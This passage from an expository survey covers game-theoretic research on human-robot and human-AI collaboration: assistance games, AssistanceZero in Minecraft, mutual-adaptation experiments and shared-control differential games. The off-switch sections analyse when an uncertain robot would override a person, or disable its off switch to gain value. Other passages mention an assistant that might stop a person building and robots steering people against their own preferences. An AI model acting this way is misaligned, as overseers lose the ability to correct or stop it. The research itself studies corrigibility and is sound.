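|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

This solution still assumes that the person can work out what the robot believes. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference (whose lead author is not the Li of the rover experiments), give the person only an estimate of it. The estimate comes from a particle filter, which tracks something hidden by keeping many guesses at once:

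1. Start with 100 guesses at the robot's belief.
2. After each round, update every guess as a robot with that belief would have updated it.
3. Give more weight to guesses that make the robot's latest action likely.
4. Draw a new set of 100 guesses in proportion to the weights.

For instance, if the person wants soup and the robot reaches for the spinach, the person gives more weight to the possibility that the robot expects salad, and can choose an action that corrects this expectation.

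Li and colleagues compared their algorithm with the rational and noisy versions of Malik and colleagues' method, and with a method that learns the behaviour of several agents at once. In a kitchen game, their robot ended up assigning the highest probability to the person's true recipe, and the pair earned the most reward in the larger kitchens, which had eight or ten recipes. In a grid game, their robot also estimated the person's preferences most accurately. The comparison with the noisy version of Malik and colleagues' method is the most informative, because that version already allowed for human error and lacked only the estimate of the robot's belief.

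Further tests varied the person's rationality, β, starting from a mismatch between the robot's belief and the person's estimate of it. The belief and the estimate never converged at β = 0.5, but they did after about 260 steps at β = 1, 140 at β = 5 and 80 at β = 10. Although they converged faster at β = 10 than at β = 5, the robot learned the person's actual goal better at β = 5. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people produce fewer instructive actions.

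The algorithm relaxes the assumption on only one side. The robot can't see the person's estimate of its belief, so it uses its actual belief instead, on the grounds that the two should eventually match. It therefore still plans as if the person's estimate were correct. All the people were simulated, and nobody has shown that real people track a robot's beliefs this way.

Theoperson and the assistant also need a shared convention for what the person's actions mean. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching colours is the natural convention, but the reverse would work equally well if both sides expected it. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, show how a pair can learn a convention over many rounds without agreeing on one first.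 The person changes policy rarely while the assistant adapts quickly, which avoids the endless switching of two partners who copy each other. Over time, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption about computational complexity. Their assistant has an advantage over the cooking robots because it learns the reward after every round. The method also requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm.

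### Building houses in Minecraft

Most of these games have only a handful of possible goals, but *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations with ten block types, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

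PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at this. Most of the blocks an assistant places early in training are wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the setup is then no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

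AssistanceZero separates working out the person's goal from deciding how to help. It extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. This kind of search requires estimates of each move's reward and of what will happen next, and here both depend on the person's hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network trained to predict the block at each location in the finished house and the person's next action, and bases its search on these predictions.

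Training the assistant also required a simulated person for it to help. Simulated people that maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted real people's actions poorly. Simulations that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly because small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore combined imitation with planning. The resulting simulated person needed 245 actions to build a house alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper saved only about four actions.

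Real participants then built the same house several times, alone and with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that when someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would remove others like them.

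This is good evidence that an assistant can be useful while uncertain which of an enormous range of goals the person has, but weaker evidence about mutual adaptation. Laidlaw and colleagues fixed the simulated person's policy before training the assistant, which turns the game back into a POMDP where the assistant is the only decision-maker and the person is part of the environment. Half of the recordings showed people working with a human helper, so the simulation may have captured some of how people respond to assistance, but the simulated person could not adapt its policy to this assistant.

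### Deferring to the off switch

A robot that is unsure of its goal may have a reason to let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this in a one-round assistance game. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

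Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the person knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If it is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs 20% of the time | 8 | −2 | 4 |

Deferring to an error-free person is worth 4 more than acting, because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a rational person, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot defers because the person's decision gives it useful information about U, so it needs no built-in drive to obey.

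This depends on the robot treating the person as someone who chooses for a reason. If the robot modelled the switch as going off at random, it would learn nothing about U by waiting, and waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching itself off.

If the person errs at rate e, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e, which is less than the value of acting when e exceeds 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least 0.5, deferring is worth 10p − 10e and acting is worth 20p − 10. The robot therefore defers only when e is below 1 − p, that is, when the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good will override anyone who errs more than 1% of the time.

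Sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which ought not to offer the toddler a big red off switch. Real people also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

E[π′] is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The robot therefore gains more from deferring when it is less certain and the person is more discerning. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to beliefs and human errors of any form, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

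Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty about the human's goal matches the evidence it has. If a designer makes the robot more uncertain than that, it defers more readily but proposes worse actions, and the loss in value grows with the number of actions available.

### When the prior or the model of the person is wrong

All these incentives depend on the robot's beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the action above is good 60% of the time, but the robot believes it is good 95% of the time, and the person errs 10% of the time. The robot values acting at 9 and deferring at 8.5, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 2 and deferring 5, so the robot's overconfidence leaves the person worse off by 3, even though the robot is trying to help.

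*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related conclusion in a model where the person first sends the robot a signal about their preferences. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper advises against building AI systems on machine learning models that ignore uncertainty. It also acknowledges that its example assumes a prior known to both sides, which is unlikely in practice.

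A wrong prior about the person's goal can even leave the person with no way to correct the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one. Design A needs both new blocks at the side, while design B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assigns a probability of 0.25 to the person wanting A.

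A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if alone. If the person wants A and places a block at the side, the robot reasons that someone who wants A would always do this, while someone who wants B would do it half the time. Its belief in A rises from 0.25 to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4. This is still below half, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side, which also makes B. Whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third, the person cannot get A built.

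A pragmatic robot avoids the trap by reasoning that a person who wanted B would have started on top, because a block at the side could suggest A. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean A, however unlikely A seemed beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning finds the best possible pair of policies in games where the person can signal every goal without losing any reward. The blocks example meets this condition, but the office supplies example does not, because the person gives up a little reward to send the clearest signal. The researchers tested the idea only in simulation.

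The pragmatic robot also has a weakness, because it assumes the person is teaching, and they may not be. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that, in any game with a shared payoff, a pragmatic robot with a literal person does no better than a literal robot with a pedagogic person. The proof has three steps. A pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person, so switching to a literal robot can't help. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal person. A literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so switching to a pragmatic robot can't help.

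These two results seem to recommend opposite designs, but they concern different errors. The blocks can show both. Keep the robot's initial belief in A at 0.25, and count how often the team builds the right design when people really do want A 25% of the time, and when they want it 50% of the time:

| Person | Robot | People want A 25% of the time | People want A 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
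| Acts as if alone | Literal | 75% | 50% |
| Acts as if alone | Pragmatic | 62.5% | 75% |
| Teaches | Literal | 75% | 50% |
| Teaches | Pragmatic | 100% | 100% |

As Milli and Dragan's theorem implies, the pragmatic robot does worst with a person who isn't teaching, provided the prior is right. If the prior is badly wrong, it does better than the literal robot even with that person, because it gives more weight to their actions. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since a literal robot with the wrong prior is no longer the best response to any person. The better design therefore depends on whether the designer trusts the prior more than the model of the person.

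The available data favour the literal robot. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from 60 people who moved through a grid in which some colours of tile lost them points. Some people were only trying to earn points, while others knew that a learner would see their path. The pragmatic robot inferred the penalties less accurately than the literal one when people weren't teaching, and no more accurately when they were. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, and that this variation hurts the pragmatic robot more. Estimating how much each person taught did not help. They also found that a model that predicts people's actions better can lead to worse inferences about their goals, so improving the simulated people that assistants train with may not improve the assistants.

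Even a robot with accurate beliefs may have better options than deferring. In the off-switch example, a robot that could test the action perfectly would get 6 by disabling the switch, running the test and then deciding, which is more than it would get by deferring to a person who sometimes errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what other sources of information the robot has. It also cites work by Milli and others showing that, when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that acts on their inferred preferences can serve them better than one that follows orders. Some disobedience would then be in the person's interest, but the person may have no way to distinguish it from disobedience caused by the robot's overconfidence.

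*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic objection that an assistance game assumes the person has a reward function and leaves the robot uncertain only about which one. A wider prior, with more candidate goals in Θ, protects against leaving out the right one, but it doesn't help if people's values don't take the form of a reward function or if they change while the robot is learning them.

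## People who adapt partly to a robot

In an assistance game, the person knows what the team should aim for and the robot has to find out. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) reverses these roles. The robot knows the payoffs of a joint task, while the person starts with a wrong idea of them, because people who have never worked with a robot often don't know what it can do. The robot has to decide how much of the team's time to spend correcting that idea.

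### A person who learns one row at a time

Let R be a table of payoffs with a row for each of the robot's m actions and a column for each of the person's. Both players receive the same payoff, so their goals agree by construction. The robot knows R, but the person believes in a different table, Rᴴ. Each round has four steps:

1. The robot chooses a row, and the person sees which.
2. The person chooses the column with the highest payoff in that row of Rᴴ.
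3. Both receive the true payoff from R.
4. With probability α, the person learns the true payoffs in that row and remembers them. Otherwise they learn nothing.

This makes the robot a Stackelberg leader whose follower's best response changes with experience. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe the person as maximising a reward function that changes stochastically, but the person wants a high score throughout, and only their estimate of the payoffs changes. In another version, the person may learn the row's payoffs before responding.

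The adaptation is partial because the person learns only about the action the robot took. Someone who sees a robot knock over a bin will move the bin next time, but still won't know that the robot can't lift a full bottle.

Planning is hard if the robot can't tell whether the person has learned. Each row is then in one of three conditions (never played, possibly learned, certainly learned), which gives 3ᵐ states for m actions, or 59,049 for ten. Planning is much easier if the robot can observe the learning. Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that, once the person has learned a row, the best policy is to repeat the most valuable learned row until the end. If a better, unlearned row were worth trying in round 5, it would have been worth even more in round 4, with an extra round left to benefit, so an optimal robot would have tried it already. The computing time then grows only in proportion to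 m times the number of rounds.

### Failing on purpose

In the team's test task, a person and a robot clear a table by putting objects in bins. The robot doesn't know where the green bin is, so when it reaches for the closest bottle it may push that bin into the blue one and knock the blue one off the table. It also can't lift the farthest bottle while there is water in it. The payoff is the number of objects in the bins at the end of the round:

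| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Also moves bin | Also moves bin and empties bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up closest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A newcomer has no reason to do anything but clear the cups. Suppose there are three rounds and α = 0.9, the value that Nikolaidis and colleagues used. The person will have learned a row by the second round with probability 0.9 and by the third with probability 0.99, if the robot keeps playing it. The expected scores are:

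- Idle throughout: 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.
- Closest bottle throughout: 1 + 2.8 + 2.98 = 6.78.
- Both bottles throughout: 0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56.

So the robot reaches for both bottles in the first round, knowing it will fail, because the failure shows the person what to do. With only two rounds, the robot would do best to stay idle, which earns 4 points, compared with 3.8 and 3.6 for the alternatives. Idling is also best over three rounds if α is below about 0.63. A robot that expects a short job or a slow learner will therefore leave the person's mistake uncorrected.

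Suppose instead that the robot assumes complete adaptation, where a person may learn the whole table from any failure. It starts with the closest bottle, which gives up less reward, and then goes for both, for an expected total of 1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56. But if people learn one row at a time, they learn nothing about the water from the first failure, and the same plan yields 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6.

Nikolaidis and colleagues had 60 people from a university campus clear the table three times with a real robot. They compared a robot that planned for partial adaptation with one that planned for complete adaptation. They also varied whether the robot could observe learning. When it could, the experimenter asked people what they would do if the robot repeated its action, and typed in the result. Planning for partial adaptation raised the average score by 42% when the robot could not observe learning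 and by 52% when it could (F(1,56) = 18.58, p < 0.001). Observing learning made no significant difference.

The scores differed for the predicted reason. Six of the 10 people whose robot assumed complete adaptation and could not observe learning failed to empty the bottle in the second round. Of the 11 people in the matching partial-adaptation group, 73% had learned to empty it by then, fewer than the 90% assumed in the model, and all had by the third round. Three of them emptied it in the first round, before they had any reason to, because they had time.

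This is good evidence that people generalise less from a robot's failures than the complete-adaptation model assumes, at least in a task built to expose the difference. In simulations with randomly generated payoffs, the advantage shrank as the number of rounds grew, because the simulated people eventually learned everything anyway. The study also did not test a robot that simply asked the person to empty the bottle, which might have avoided a wasted round. The experimenter did give people some of the same information after a failure, telling them that the motors had exceeded their torque limits and briefly explaining torque.

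### Willingness to switch

People may also differ in how readily they go along with a robot, regardless of what they know about it. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) models this with a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The robot can face the door or the room. Facing the door is better because its sensor can then detect the exit, but the person doesn't know this.

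In the bounded-memory adaptation model, the person considers only the last k steps. If the robot has mostly been following a different plan, the person switches to it with probability α and otherwise keeps their own. Here α measures the person's adaptability, whereas in the table-clearing game it was the probability of learning.

The robot treats α as the hidden part of a POMDP and allows it five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose it starts by giving them equal probability, for an average of 0.5. The robot and the person then disagree, the table doesn't move, and the person insists. People with adaptability α insist with probability 1 − α, so the probabilities become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average falls to 0.25. If the person insists again, the average falls to 0.17. If they had switched the first time, it would have risen to 0.75. These figures ignore a small allowance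 for random actions. The robot keeps pushing towards the better exit while it judges that the person may switch, and gives way once it is confident that they won't.

The experiment ran online with 69 people, who clicked buttons and watched videos of the table turning. The researchers excluded anyone who already preferred the robot's plan, and they started the table slightly rotated so that the worse exit position looked closer. One group worked with the adaptive robot, another with a fixed robot that never gave way, and a third with a cross-trained robot, which swapped roles with the person to learn their preference.

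With the adaptive robot, 57% of people used the better plan, compared with 26% of those with the cross-trained robot (p = 0.036). Everyone with the fixed robot used the better plan, because there was no other way to finish, but people rated it less trustworthy than the adaptive one (p = 0.048). Their satisfaction did not differ significantly. Some who refused to adapt to the fixed robot called it "stubborn".

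In a pilot with 30 people, when k = 1, the person and robot swapped plans at the same moment and then swapped back in 23% of cases, like the copying pair in the careful-or-fast job. The robot then mistook the person's return to their original plan for a concession. With k = 3, the robot remembered enough to recognize that the person was going back to the plan they had wanted from the start.

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, expected that people who had seen the robot give way would trust it more and then give way themselves. They had 43 people do the table task twice, with the robot's estimate of α reset in between. Trust rose among those who had insisted, but only 13% of them switched the second time.

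In a follow-up, 58 people each carried the table with the robot and then met it in a hallway, where either the person or the robot had to step aside. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79% insisted again. Of those who had adapted, only half adapted again. One person explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

Because the robot gave way, people had learned that insisting works. As with the rigid partner in the careful-or-fast job, one side gets its way by refusing to switch, but here that side is the person. The bounded-memory model can't represent this, because it treats α as a fixed trait and doesn't include the person's estimate of the robot's willingness to switch. Nikolaidis and colleagues suspect that people adapt less the more they expect the robot to adapt, but leave this to be tested.

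### Training partners for partners who adapt

An AI partner that prepares for such people has to model someone who is modelling it. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, use a version of the POMDP in which the hidden state includes the other player's beliefs and way of adapting. Solving it exactly is intractable, so they approximate it by training agents in levels:

- Level 0 consists of scripted cooks, each of which makes one recipe and ignores its partner.
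- Level 1 agents train with the scripted cooks and learn to adapt to whichever they get.
- The level 2 agent trains with a set of level 1 agents, which no longer learn but still adapt their behaviour during play.

All the training partners are therefore simulations. The task is a version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks can make any of three recipes, as long as both choose the same one. Each recipe needs one ingredient from each side of a divided kitchen, and the cooks can't talk. They have 40 time steps to deliver a dish, and each pair plays five episodes in a row.

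Two adaptive agents trained together tend to develop private habits. Agents trained this way succeeded every time with their own partners but 18.75% of the time with unfamiliar ones, sometimes failing even when both agents had settled on the same recipe. Biswas and colleagues prove that training in levels can't produce such habits, but the proof relies heavily on three assumptions: the scripted cooks have no private habits, each level stays frozen while the next one learns, and some policy works well with every partner in the set.

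They compared NestRL with existing methods for adapting to an unknown partner. PACE rewards an agent for identifying its partner, LIAM and LIAMX train it to predict what the partner will see and do, LILI has it learn from the previous episode, and Generalist relies on memory alone. These methods normally train with scripted partners, and they succeeded about 95% of the time with those. With adaptive partners they had not met before, the success rates were:

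| Method | Trained with scripted partners | Trained with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| NestRL's own network | 63% | 82% |

When trained with the same kind of partners as NestRL, every method improved, and three did better than NestRL's own network, though PACE was ahead by only one point. The gains were statistically significant across partners for four of the six methods. So the partners an agent trains with matter more than how it represents them.

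The agents' behaviour explains the gains. A level 1 agent learns to wait until it sees which recipe its partner is making, and in 85.5% of episodes it committed after the scripted cook did. Two agents that both wait get stuck. The level 2 agent has trained with partners that wait, so it learns to go first. It committed before its partner in 79.6% of episodes, and when it led, the partner took up its recipe 84% of the time. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (Van Zoelen et al., 2021) had earlier described waiting and taking the initiative as patterns in real human-robot teams.

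Leading is less useful if the partner can't follow. In a larger kitchen with six recipes, each partner could make only two, and the AI had to discover which. NestRL succeeded 77% of the time and the best other method 41%, although the other methods had trained only with scripted partners. NestRL's agent picked up an ingredient and watched how its partner responded. Partners who could use the ingredient reacted after a median of 12 steps, and those who couldn't reacted after 29. When the agent guessed wrong, it switched to a suitable ingredient 61% of the time, but only 21% of those episodes ended in a delivered dish.

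OpenAI's GPT-6.1 had no training for the game and chose its moves from written descriptions of the kitchen. It succeeded 89% of the time when its partner could make anything. Its success rate fell to 33% when the partner's abilities were limited, though in that condition it rose from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth. The model led well but was slow to detect when its partner could not follow.

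Biswas and colleagues then tested NestRL with 25 people, who each played two rounds of five episodes with it and two with PACE. The teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). People rated NestRL as more adaptive (4.42 vs. 2.56 out of 7) and felt less rushed with it. Their success rate rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. The results are encouraging, but the sample is small, and the rise in success doesn't show which side was adapting. The simulated partners mostly followed NestRL's lead, and the people may have done the same.

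The person loses nothing by following the agent in this kitchen because every recipe earns the same reward. If the person preferred one recipe, an agent trained to commit first could lead the team to make another, as the AI did in the careful-or-fast job, and its success rate would still look excellent. Biswas and colleagues leave tasks with partly conflicting goals, and people with private preferences, to future work.

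### How rarely both sides adapt

Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works on the subject and recorded who adapted to whom. In 23, neither side adapted, because the design covered a single exchange. The person adapted to the AI in 12, the AI adapted to the person in eight, and both adapted in seven. Only 11 of the 50 followed people for more than one episode, and changes such as growing dependence or lost skill can only appear over longer periods. Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover the range of mechanisms, not to sample the field, so seven in 50 is a rough indication of how scarce studies of mutual adaptation are.

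*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) found two-way adaptation in 84% of the papers it reviewed. The review searched for papers about mutual adaptation, so the figures don't conflict. The evidence is thin even in this literature. Several of the studies had ten or fewer participants, and researchers used "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. The search stopped before January 2024.

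### Wrong about the robot, or wanting something else

Suppose that, in the careful-or-fast job, the person prefers careful work because they think the AI makes mistakes when it hurries. If they are wrong, a few good fast rounds should change their mind, but those rounds will change nothing if the person prefers careful work for its own sake. The person makes the same choices at the start in both cases. Nikolaidis and colleagues' game predicts only the first kind of misalignment, which comes from a false belief about capability and ends once the person corrects it. By the third round of table clearing, everyone had emptied the bottle and no longer had any reason to disagree with the robot.

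Table carrying is less clear, because the people who switched never learned why the robot's plan was better. Some made up reasons, such as that the robot might be unable to move backwards. In the hallway task, there was no such reason. The experimenters asked people which side they preferred and gave the robot the same preference, so there was a conflict that no hidden fact could settle. In a separate test with 65 people, 48% gave way, close to the 57% who did so in table carrying. People apparently defer to a robot about as often whether or not it knows something they don't, so switching is poor evidence that someone had been mistaken.

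*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), an overview of this work, describes a robot that maximises its own reward function, which differs from the person's. With probability α, the person responds as if the robot's function were theirs. This change helps them if the robot's function is a better estimate of what they will get. If the function is just what the robot's designer wanted, the same formula describes a person giving up their own goal for somebody else's. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) write that their robot guides people "sometimes against the human's own preference", and justify this by saying it leads them to a better strategy.

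That justification depends on the robot being right, which these models assume. If someone insists on turning the table their way because they can see a child in the doorway, the robot would infer that their adaptability is zero. The table-carrying robot would give way to them after a few steps, but the table-clearing robot would conclude that they hadn't learned the payoffs yet, and it can't find out that its own payoffs are wrong.

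## Shared control when each side estimates the other's goal

In the table-clearing example, the robot had the payoffs and the same objective as the person. But when a person and a robot push on one object, each may have to estimate how much weight the other gives to deviations from the target and how hard the other will push, based on motion that both are producing. Engineers usually model this with linear-quadratic differential games, which are simple enough that they can compute the equilibria directly.

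### Two pushing one object

In a linear-quadratic game, the state x changes at a rate that depends linearly on the state and on both players' inputs:

dx/dt = Ax + B_H u_H + B_R u_R.

Each player i pays a quadratic cost that accumulates over time:

J_i = ∫ (xᵀQ_i x + u_HᵀR_iH u_H + u_RᵀR_iR u_R) dt.

For a person (H) and a robot (R) moving a tool, x would hold the tool's distance from its target and its speed, and the inputs would be the two forces. For player i, Q_i sets the penalty on the error, and the R matrices set the penalties on each side's effort. In equilibrium, both players push in proportion to the error. The constants of proportion, called gains, come from coupled Riccati equations, one for each player, each containing the other player's gain.

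With a single state variable, the algebra fits on a few lines. Let x be the distance from the target, changing at rate u_H + u_R, and let player i pay ∫ (q_i x² + u_i²) dt. Each pushes back with u_i = −p_i x, so the distance shrinks at rate p_H + p_R. From a starting distance x₀, the person pays

(q_H + p_H²) x₀² ÷ 2(p_H + p_R).

Holding the robot's gain fixed and minimising over p_H gives the condition for a feedback Nash equilibrium, and the robot's condition is the same with the labels swapped:

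q_H = p_H² + 2p_H p_R.

If q_H = q_R = 3, both equilibrium gains are 1 and the joint cost is 2x₀². If the two minimised their joint cost instead, both gains would be √3, or about 1.73, and the joint cost would be about 1.73x₀². After one unit of time, the object would have 3% of the distance left to travel, compared with 14% in the equilibrium.

They don't get there on their own, because each one's cost includes all of their own effort, while the benefit is shared. If only the person raised their gain from 1 to 1.73, their cost would rise from 1 to 1.10 (in units of x₀²) while the robot's fell to 0.73. Both want the same state, but each would rather the other made the effort, and in that sense their goals are only partly aligned.

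An obvious remedy is to make the robot care about the person's effort too. Musić and Hirche, in *Haptic Shared Control for Human-Robot Collaboration*, give their robot a cost that counts the tracking error, its own effort and the person's effort. The table includes a robot of this kind, one that minimises the joint cost while the person still minimises only their own:

| | Person's gain | Robot's gain | Person's cost | Robot's cost | Joint cost |
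|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person pushes, robot does nothing | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 | 0.87 | 2.60 |
| Each minimises own cost | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Robot minimises joint cost, person own cost | 0.65 | 1.96 | 0.65 | 1.31 | 1.96 |
| Both minimise joint cost | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.73 |

The robot nearly doubles its gain, but the person exerts less effort in response, and the joint cost barely changes. The person gets almost all of the benefit. This is fine if the robot's extra effort matters little, but bad in physical rehabilitation, where the aim is for the patient to exert effort.

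### A robot that helps less as the person does more

*Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction*, published by Yanan Li and colleagues in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2019, addresses shared control in which the person and the robot each estimate the other's goal. In the task, as described in *Ask this robot for a helping hand* (Drnach and Ting, 2019), a person moves a handle on the end of a robot arm to a set point in a plane. The person and the robot can both push the handle, so each can push the other off course. Earlier robots either overpowered the person, which reduces the error but could hurt someone, or gave way easily, which lets the error grow.

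Li's robot compares expected and actual motion, and uses the difference to estimate the person's strategy, meaning how they turn errors into pushes. In the one-variable game, suppose x = 1, the robot's gain is 1, and it estimates the person's gain at 0.5. It expects x to fall at a rate of 1.5. If x actually falls at a rate of 2, the person must be contributing 1, so their gain is 1. The Nash condition then gives their weight on the error as q_H = 1² + 2 × 1 × 1 = 3.

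Real measurements are noisy, so the estimate moves gradually. Musić and Hirche extended Li's estimator from reaching a point to following a moving target. With one variable, its main update takes the form

dp̂_H/dt = α x (x̂ − x),

where p̂_H is the estimated gain, x̂ is the predicted position and α sets the speed of learning. If the object is on the positive side and gets closer to the target than predicted, x̂ − x is positive and the estimate rises. When x is zero, the estimate doesn't change at all. A robot therefore learns nothing about its partner while the object sits on target, and Musić and Hirche had their target follow a sum of sine waves to keep the errors coming.

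The robot then changes its own objective to suit the person. As a simple illustration of how one rule can both help and hinder, suppose the robot always sets its weight so that q_H + q_R = 6:

| Person's weight | Robot's weight | Person's gain | Robot's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.23 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.45 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | 2.83 | −0.18 |

The robot does most of the pushing when the person hardly pushes, and none when the person cares a lot about the task. If the person cares even more, the robot's gain turns negative and it pushes the object away from the target, as a training opponent would.

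In simulations, Li and colleagues' robot adapted to a person whose strategy changed slowly, as if recovering strength, and to one whose strategy varied a great deal, as it might after an injury. In experiments with healthy people, it gave more help when the person was too weak to complete the reach, and moved from assisting to competing as they improved. Drnach and Ting add that giving slightly less help than someone needs can stop them from slacking. Their account supports the claim that the robot switches roles, but it gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much people benefit. According to Imperial College London's *Imperial experts create robot helper to understand and respond to human movement*, Li's team planned to apply the method to rehabilitation after neurological injury and to shared driving.

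This robot deliberately works against what the person is trying to do at that moment, on the theory that this will make them stronger later. A trainer does the same, but can usually tell whether someone is pushing hard because they have recovered or because they urgently need to reach something. A robot that judges only by errors and forces can't tell the difference. In a car with shared control, the urgent push could come from a driver swerving to avoid a cyclist.

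People may also not play the equilibrium. Musić and Hirche object that earlier studies of reaching do not support the cost function that Li and colleagues assumed for the person. One of those studies found that people minimise jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. In Musić and Hirche's own experiment, an operator used a haptic device, a motorised handle that pushes back, to keep a virtual tool on a moving target. Tracking improved when the robot helped. The robot's feedback gains also settled to constant values, and Musić and Hirche conclude from this that the operator and robot had reached an equilibrium.

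But a person who had just found a comfortable way of pushing would also show steady gains. In the one-variable game, any pair of positive gains is an equilibrium for some pair of weights, because p_i² + 2p_i p_j is always positive. *The Inverse Problem of Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2022) derives a test of whether any costs could make a given pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, but with one state variable, almost anything people did would pass it.

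A better test is whether people change their strategy when the robot changes its own. According to LURPA's *Life Sciences* page, they do so in a way consistent with game theory, and a single setting for the level of assistance can guide them towards particular ways of interacting. The controller in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* also allows for people's finite planning horizon instead of assuming that they plan indefinitely far ahead.

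### When both sides are learning

The robot's estimate of q_H = 3 relied on the unstated assumption that the person was responding to the robot's true objective, which a person who has just met the robot doesn't know.

Suppose both true weights are 3, but the person expects little help and estimates the robot's weight at about 0.81. The equilibrium gains for weights of 3 and 0.81 are 1.5 and 0.25, so the person uses a gain of 1.5. If the robot assumes that the person knows its weight, it infers from this high gain that the person's weight is 4.6. It therefore leaves more of the work to the person and sets its own gain to 0.79. The person likewise assumes that the robot knows the person's weight, and infers from the gain of 0.79 that the robot's weight is 2.4. Both inferences are wrong because each side attributes the other's gain to the other's true weight alone, when it also depends on the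 other's mistaken estimate.

A robot that knew what the person expected would avoid this. It would look for the weight that makes someone push with a gain of 1.5 when they expect a partner with a weight of 0.81, and would find the correct value, 3, from the first push.

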